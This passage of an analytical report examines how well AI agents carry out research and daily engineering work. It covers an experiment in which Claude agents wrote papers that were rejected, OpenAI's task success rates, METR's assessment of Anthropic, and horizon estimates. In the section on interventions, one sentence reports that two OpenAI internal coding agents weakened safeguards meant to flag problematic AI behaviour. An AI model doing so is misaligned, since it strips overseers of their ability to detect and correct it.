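Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents work that no program could check. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's internal numbers. The other was how to detect when a model that analyzes tables becomes less accurate on new data.

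Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to computers for experiments. The original authors then graded its two papers like conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. People fixed one fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but that did not happen.

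The agents failed at deciding what to do next. Their first ideas resembled the original authors' early approaches, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. A reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

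The agents also lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get. Kirgis and colleagues blame the way agents summarize their history as the context window fills. A harness fault forced one agent to restart from its files 14 times and the other five times, yet the two runs failed in much the same way, so losing the conversation was probably not the main reason for the poor research.

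A third run repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and got similar results. This agent also managed its budget badly, but by spending too quickly, and it used up the $3,000 in just over two days.

The graders were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They also gave no human researcher the same six days, so the rejections don't show that a person would have done better in that time. But the agents' own reviewer raised many of the same criticisms, so bias alone probably doesn't explain the rejections.

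### Why the results differ

The Bun agents could check the correct behaviour at any time, because the old program and its tests defined it. A failing test also pointed to a specific fault. A reviewer who calls an experiment unconvincing gives much less direction. Small edits won't get the work accepted, and the researcher may need a better experiment or an entirely different question.

Other differences could also explain the gap. The Bun project had a stronger model, about 55 times as much money and an expert who corrected the process throughout. The C compiler makes these explanations less convincing, since Carlini used an older model than Kirgis and colleagues did, and his agents worked largely unsupervised. Running them still cost more than six times as much as one research run, but the research agents had money left over.

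Research itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving AI models, a task where a program could score each attempt. Their own result fits METR's tests, in which models did poorly on tasks that needed judgement. Researchers could make a cleaner comparison by giving the same agents the same project twice, once with a full set of tests and once with only a general description.

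### What one success can prove

A case report can show that something is possible, but not how likely another company's attempt is to succeed. The Bun translation shows that agents can translate half a million lines of working code under an engineer's supervision. Even if Sumner had announced the project in advance and would have reported a failure, one success would be strong evidence only against success rates below 5%.

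Companies also choose which projects to describe, and both companies behind these three projects, Anthropic and Cursor, sell the models or tools they were demonstrating. Anthropic says that its developers moved ten code packages to new languages in a month, which suggests that Bun wasn't just luck, but we would need to know how many attempts they abandoned to calculate a success rate. Carlini's account is more informative than most because he also gave earlier models the same task and reported the results. The first Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that couldn't handle large projects.

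The same selection can distort claims about research done by AI. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many generated papers to a conference and mention only the accepted ones. But the number of submissions is known for the AI Scientist-v2 system. Reviewers at a workshop received three of its papers and scored one of them above the acceptance threshold.

Human help can be just as hard to see. The price of the Bun translation doesn't include the years people spent on its test suite, and the price of the compiler doesn't include Carlini's work on the tests. A company without such tests would have to write them first, which might take longer than the agents' work.

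Two rejections are also weak evidence that an agent can't write an acceptable paper. If an agent succeeded half the time, two independent attempts would both fail a quarter of the time. The logs are stronger evidence of a real weakness, because they repeatedly show agents giving up good ideas early and never starting again.

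## Agents in everyday use at companies

Records of everyday use include jobs that went badly, whereas companies choose which showcase projects to write about. OpenAI has published the most detailed of these records, covering the coding agents that its research staff use to write software, run experiments and get technical help. The staff decide which tasks to hand over, so the records measure success only on those tasks.

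### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often agents completed a task without anyone intervening.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The approach comes from OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI used the researchers' own sessions rather than a fixed set of tasks, grouped them by the estimated time a person would need, and had an AI classifier judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the new figures are not a direct continuation of the September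 series.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a lot. If a third of all tasks had no clear outcome and the agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, their success rate on all tasks could be anywhere between 31% and 64%. The task lengths are also estimated rather than measured.

Success falls with task length more slowly than the half-life model predicts. Under that model, doubling the length squares the success rate, so October's 46% would fall to 21%, but the actual rate was 35%. March's 23% would fall to 5%, but the actual rate was 13%. This pattern arises when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as they do in METR's suite. Researchers probably add to it by choosing what to delegate, since they are unlikely to give an agent a six-hour job they expect it to fail.

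### From watching a run to writing server code

The kind of work affected completion rates more than the length of the task did. OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work covers August to mid-October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the rates for technical questions and training environments.

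| Kind of work | Estimated success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Some rows are broad categories and others are single kinds of task, so they may overlap.

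Dependencies between steps could explain part of the spread. Monitoring a training run consists of many similar checks, and an agent that misses a warning at one can notice it at the next. Inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users, has to fit a large existing system, and one incompatible part can stop the code from working. Launching a run takes fewer steps than writing this code, but a single wrong setting can ruin the run. The kinds of work also differ in the skills they need and in how easily the agent can tell that something is wrong, so the table does not isolate the effect of dependencies.

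The spread also makes the rise since March harder to interpret. Suppose that in March researchers gave agents only tasks with a 25% success rate, and that by October 39% of the tasks were monitoring, with a 79% success rate, while the rest stayed at 25%. Overall success would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The real change in tasks was surely less extreme. But in September, OpenAI reported notable growth since January in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work they do best. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

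The mix could also have shifted toward harder tasks. A researcher who has seen an agent fix a simple fault may next give it a harder one that would take her just as long. The success rate would then understate the agents' progress.

A pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave everyone the same job, so a change in delegation cannot explain its result. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. But the pilot used only one task, which had a measurable result, and people worked alongside the models. It therefore measures how much a better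 model helps a person, not what the model can finish alone.

### Interventions and parallel agents

In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The agents' overall success rate, with and without help, was therefore more than twice their rate without help. If they completed 13% of such tasks alone, as in March, they completed more than 26% in total. This estimate is rough because the 13% comes from the updated method.

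Counting interventions does not measure how much work the agent saved, because an intervention can be one sentence that points to the right file or an hour of repairs. Researchers also intervene when they change their minds, which is no fault of the agent. Even a run without interventions may leave work to do. TechRadar reports that seemingly complete assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Success rates also do not count damage outside the task. In a separate incident report in October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

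An agent that finishes only 35% of six-hour tasks still saves time on average if checking its work takes less than about two hours. This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents so highly. In a survey that posed a hypothetical trade, their median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months.

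By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) specifies that the four-agent figure refers to periods of peak use. OpenAI's September counts include helpers that other agents start. If the November counts do too, a researcher who gives one task to an agent that divides it among three helpers counts as running four agents. The figures are therefore poor evidence that people work on four separate projects at once.

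Total running time is easier to interpret. In October, the agents ran for about 46 hours per researcher per calendar day (5.7 eight-hour workdays), 11 times as much as in May. That is equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock for each researcher.

Supervising agents takes attention. If a researcher runs four agents and each needs her once an hour, they interrupt her every 15 minutes on average, nearly as often as the office workers in González and Mark's study switched projects.

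Spending has grown too. The median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. These amounts do not measure results. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI gives other causes for such increases, including more expensive models and changes in how models and their harnesses behave.

People still supply most of the direction. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced. Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to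 people, according to Infobae. These accounts rely on memory, and the line between having an idea and making it work is vague. One researcher said the main idea was his but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

### Assistance and autonomy at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding it up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that share very uncertain.

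Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. They told METR that research advances mostly through AI-assisted work rather than fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Similarly, agents at OpenAI do more and more of the work, but people usually decide what it is for.

In informal polls, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

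Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also denied a small number of METR's requests for data. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

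METR's independence makes its conclusions more credible than a company's own. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The commentator Zvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking to confirm one. But team members disagreed somewhat, and readers have to trust the team's judgement about evidence that isn't public.

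The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both can be true, because companies also spend on staff and experiments. Naam criticizes Anthropic for publishing less detailed data than OpenAI, so his own argument relies on data from OpenAI and Google.

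### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam estimates that the longest tasks agents can complete 80% of the time at work take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam describes the chart as very similar to OpenAI's, but it covers a single period and so cannot show a trend. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, so the difference is not evidence that OpenAI's agents are better.

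He compares these lengths with estimates from benchmark scores. METR has not published horizons for all the newest models, so forecasters estimate them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models that METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the index. If T₀ is a measured horizon and a newer model scores d points higher, its estimated horizon is

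T = T₀ × 2^(d/5)

In these estimates, a model that scores ten points higher has a horizon four times as long. Naam finds that the estimates are 33 times the work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google, which puts the work horizons at roughly nine hours and six hours, respectively.

These gaps depend on whether extrapolated horizons are used and on whose working time counts. The longest 80% horizon METR measured on its older suite is 3 hours 6 minutes, for Claude Mythos Preview. METR times newcomers, and specialists might be up to ten times as fast.

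| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Naam's comparison with extrapolated horizons | 33 times | 41 times |
| Comparison with Mythos Preview's measured horizon | 12 times | 21 times |
| Naam's comparison, if specialists are 10 times as fast | 3.3 times | 4.1 times |
| Measured horizon, if specialists are 10 times as fast | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |

The last row is probably too favourable to the benchmark. Mythos Preview dates from early 2026, and the models in use by October were newer, so their horizons on METR's tasks would probably be longer than 3 hours. The factor of ten is also the top of the range for specialists. The correction applies only if the companies estimated how long their own researchers would need. If the estimates assume a newcomer, the working times are already comparable with METR's.

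Even so, the adjustments show that Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 do not measure how much harder real work is. Part of each ratio is an extrapolation, and another part may come from comparing newcomers' time with specialists' time. Naam acknowledges the difference in speed and argues that it is too small to explain gaps of this size. That is true of his own figures, but the messiness of ordinary work could easily explain a gap of only three or four times.

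Even after these corrections, he is right that a manager who reads that a model has a horizon of several hours should not expect it to finish four out of five of her staff's three-hour tasks without help. OpenAI's agents, working for people who know them well, finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This claim matters more for forecasts than the size of the gap does. A constant difference in speed between specialists and METR's testers could not explain a widening gap.

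OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check. Drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month, and placing the tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of the two groups), gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

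The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's new suite. The 80% horizon hardly grew, so Naam's argument is much stronger at 80% than at 50%. But the 80% values are less certain, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the calculation. October's value matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by chance, since Naam reached that figure by adjusting a lower one upward.

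Impossible or unclear requests could make the 80% horizon look more stagnant than it is. Suppose a share u of requests fails whatever the agent does, and the agent succeeds on a share S of the others. The observed success rate is then

observed success = (1 − u) × S

If agents can't complete a share u of requests, and u is 20%, even a perfect agent can succeed on only 80% of them. Better models can't raise that limit, so progress shows up mainly on longer tasks, where the success rate is well below 80%. Dividing OpenAI's success rates by 1 − u and recalculating gives the 80% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time) for the requests that agents could complete.

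| Share of requests that always fail | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 15 min | 26 min | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 19 min | 44 min | 2.3 times |

With u at 20%, the 80% horizon grows almost as fast as the 50% horizon did in the first calculation. Naam considered hopeless requests and found that they didn't change any of his overall conclusions much. This calculation supports his conclusion about the size of the gap, since 44 minutes is still only a twelfth of the nine hours estimated from benchmarks. His conclusion about growth is less secure, because a modest share of hopeless requests can hide much of the improvement.

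Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could also distort the trend. The records would understate growth in the horizon if researchers gave agents harder work of the same length each month, and overstate it if they learned to delegate only what agents do well. OpenAI could remove this uncertainty by giving each new model the same sample of requests from March, with the same files and classifier.

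### More code and few more releases

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who use the agents also build them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) studied software development outside the AI laboratories and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Releases of finished versions to users rose by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

One explanation is that writing code is only part of producing a release. Developers also have to decide what to build, test it, agree on changes and fix whatever breaks when the parts come together. Suppose coding takes a share f of the time for a release, and AI makes it s times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The new time, as a share of the old, is

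(1 − f) + f/s

A rise of 180% means that coding is 2.8 times as fast (s = 2.8), and 30% more releases means that each takes 1/1.3, or 77%, of the old time. These figures are consistent if coding originally took up about 36% of the time per release (f = 0.36). In that case, even if coding took no time, the number of releases would rise by only about 56%.

This calculation is an illustration, since 180% is the largest effect that Demirer and colleagues found and may not come from the same developers as the 30%. Other explanations are possible. Agents may write more code than a release needs, or code that somebody later has to replace. Developers may also put more into each release, a gain that counting releases would miss. The flat downloads are weak evidence against this last explanation, because people have limited time to try new software, however good it is.

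Coding activity, like partial credit on a benchmark, goes up with every part an agent completes, but a release requires all the essential parts to work together. If an agent writes nine of ten components in an afternoon, coding activity rises a lot. But if the tenth has to make the other nine work together and takes a person two weeks to write, the release comes out only slightly earlier.

OpenAI has seen similar growth in its own activity. Its researchers write code faster, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the available computing power had also grown. OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these measures. As agents take over some tasks, the hardest ones to automate take up more of people's time and limit the speed of the whole project. An improvement in monitoring training runs, where agents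 already succeed 79% of the time, might therefore speed up research less than the same improvement in writing inference code, where they succeed 25% of the time.
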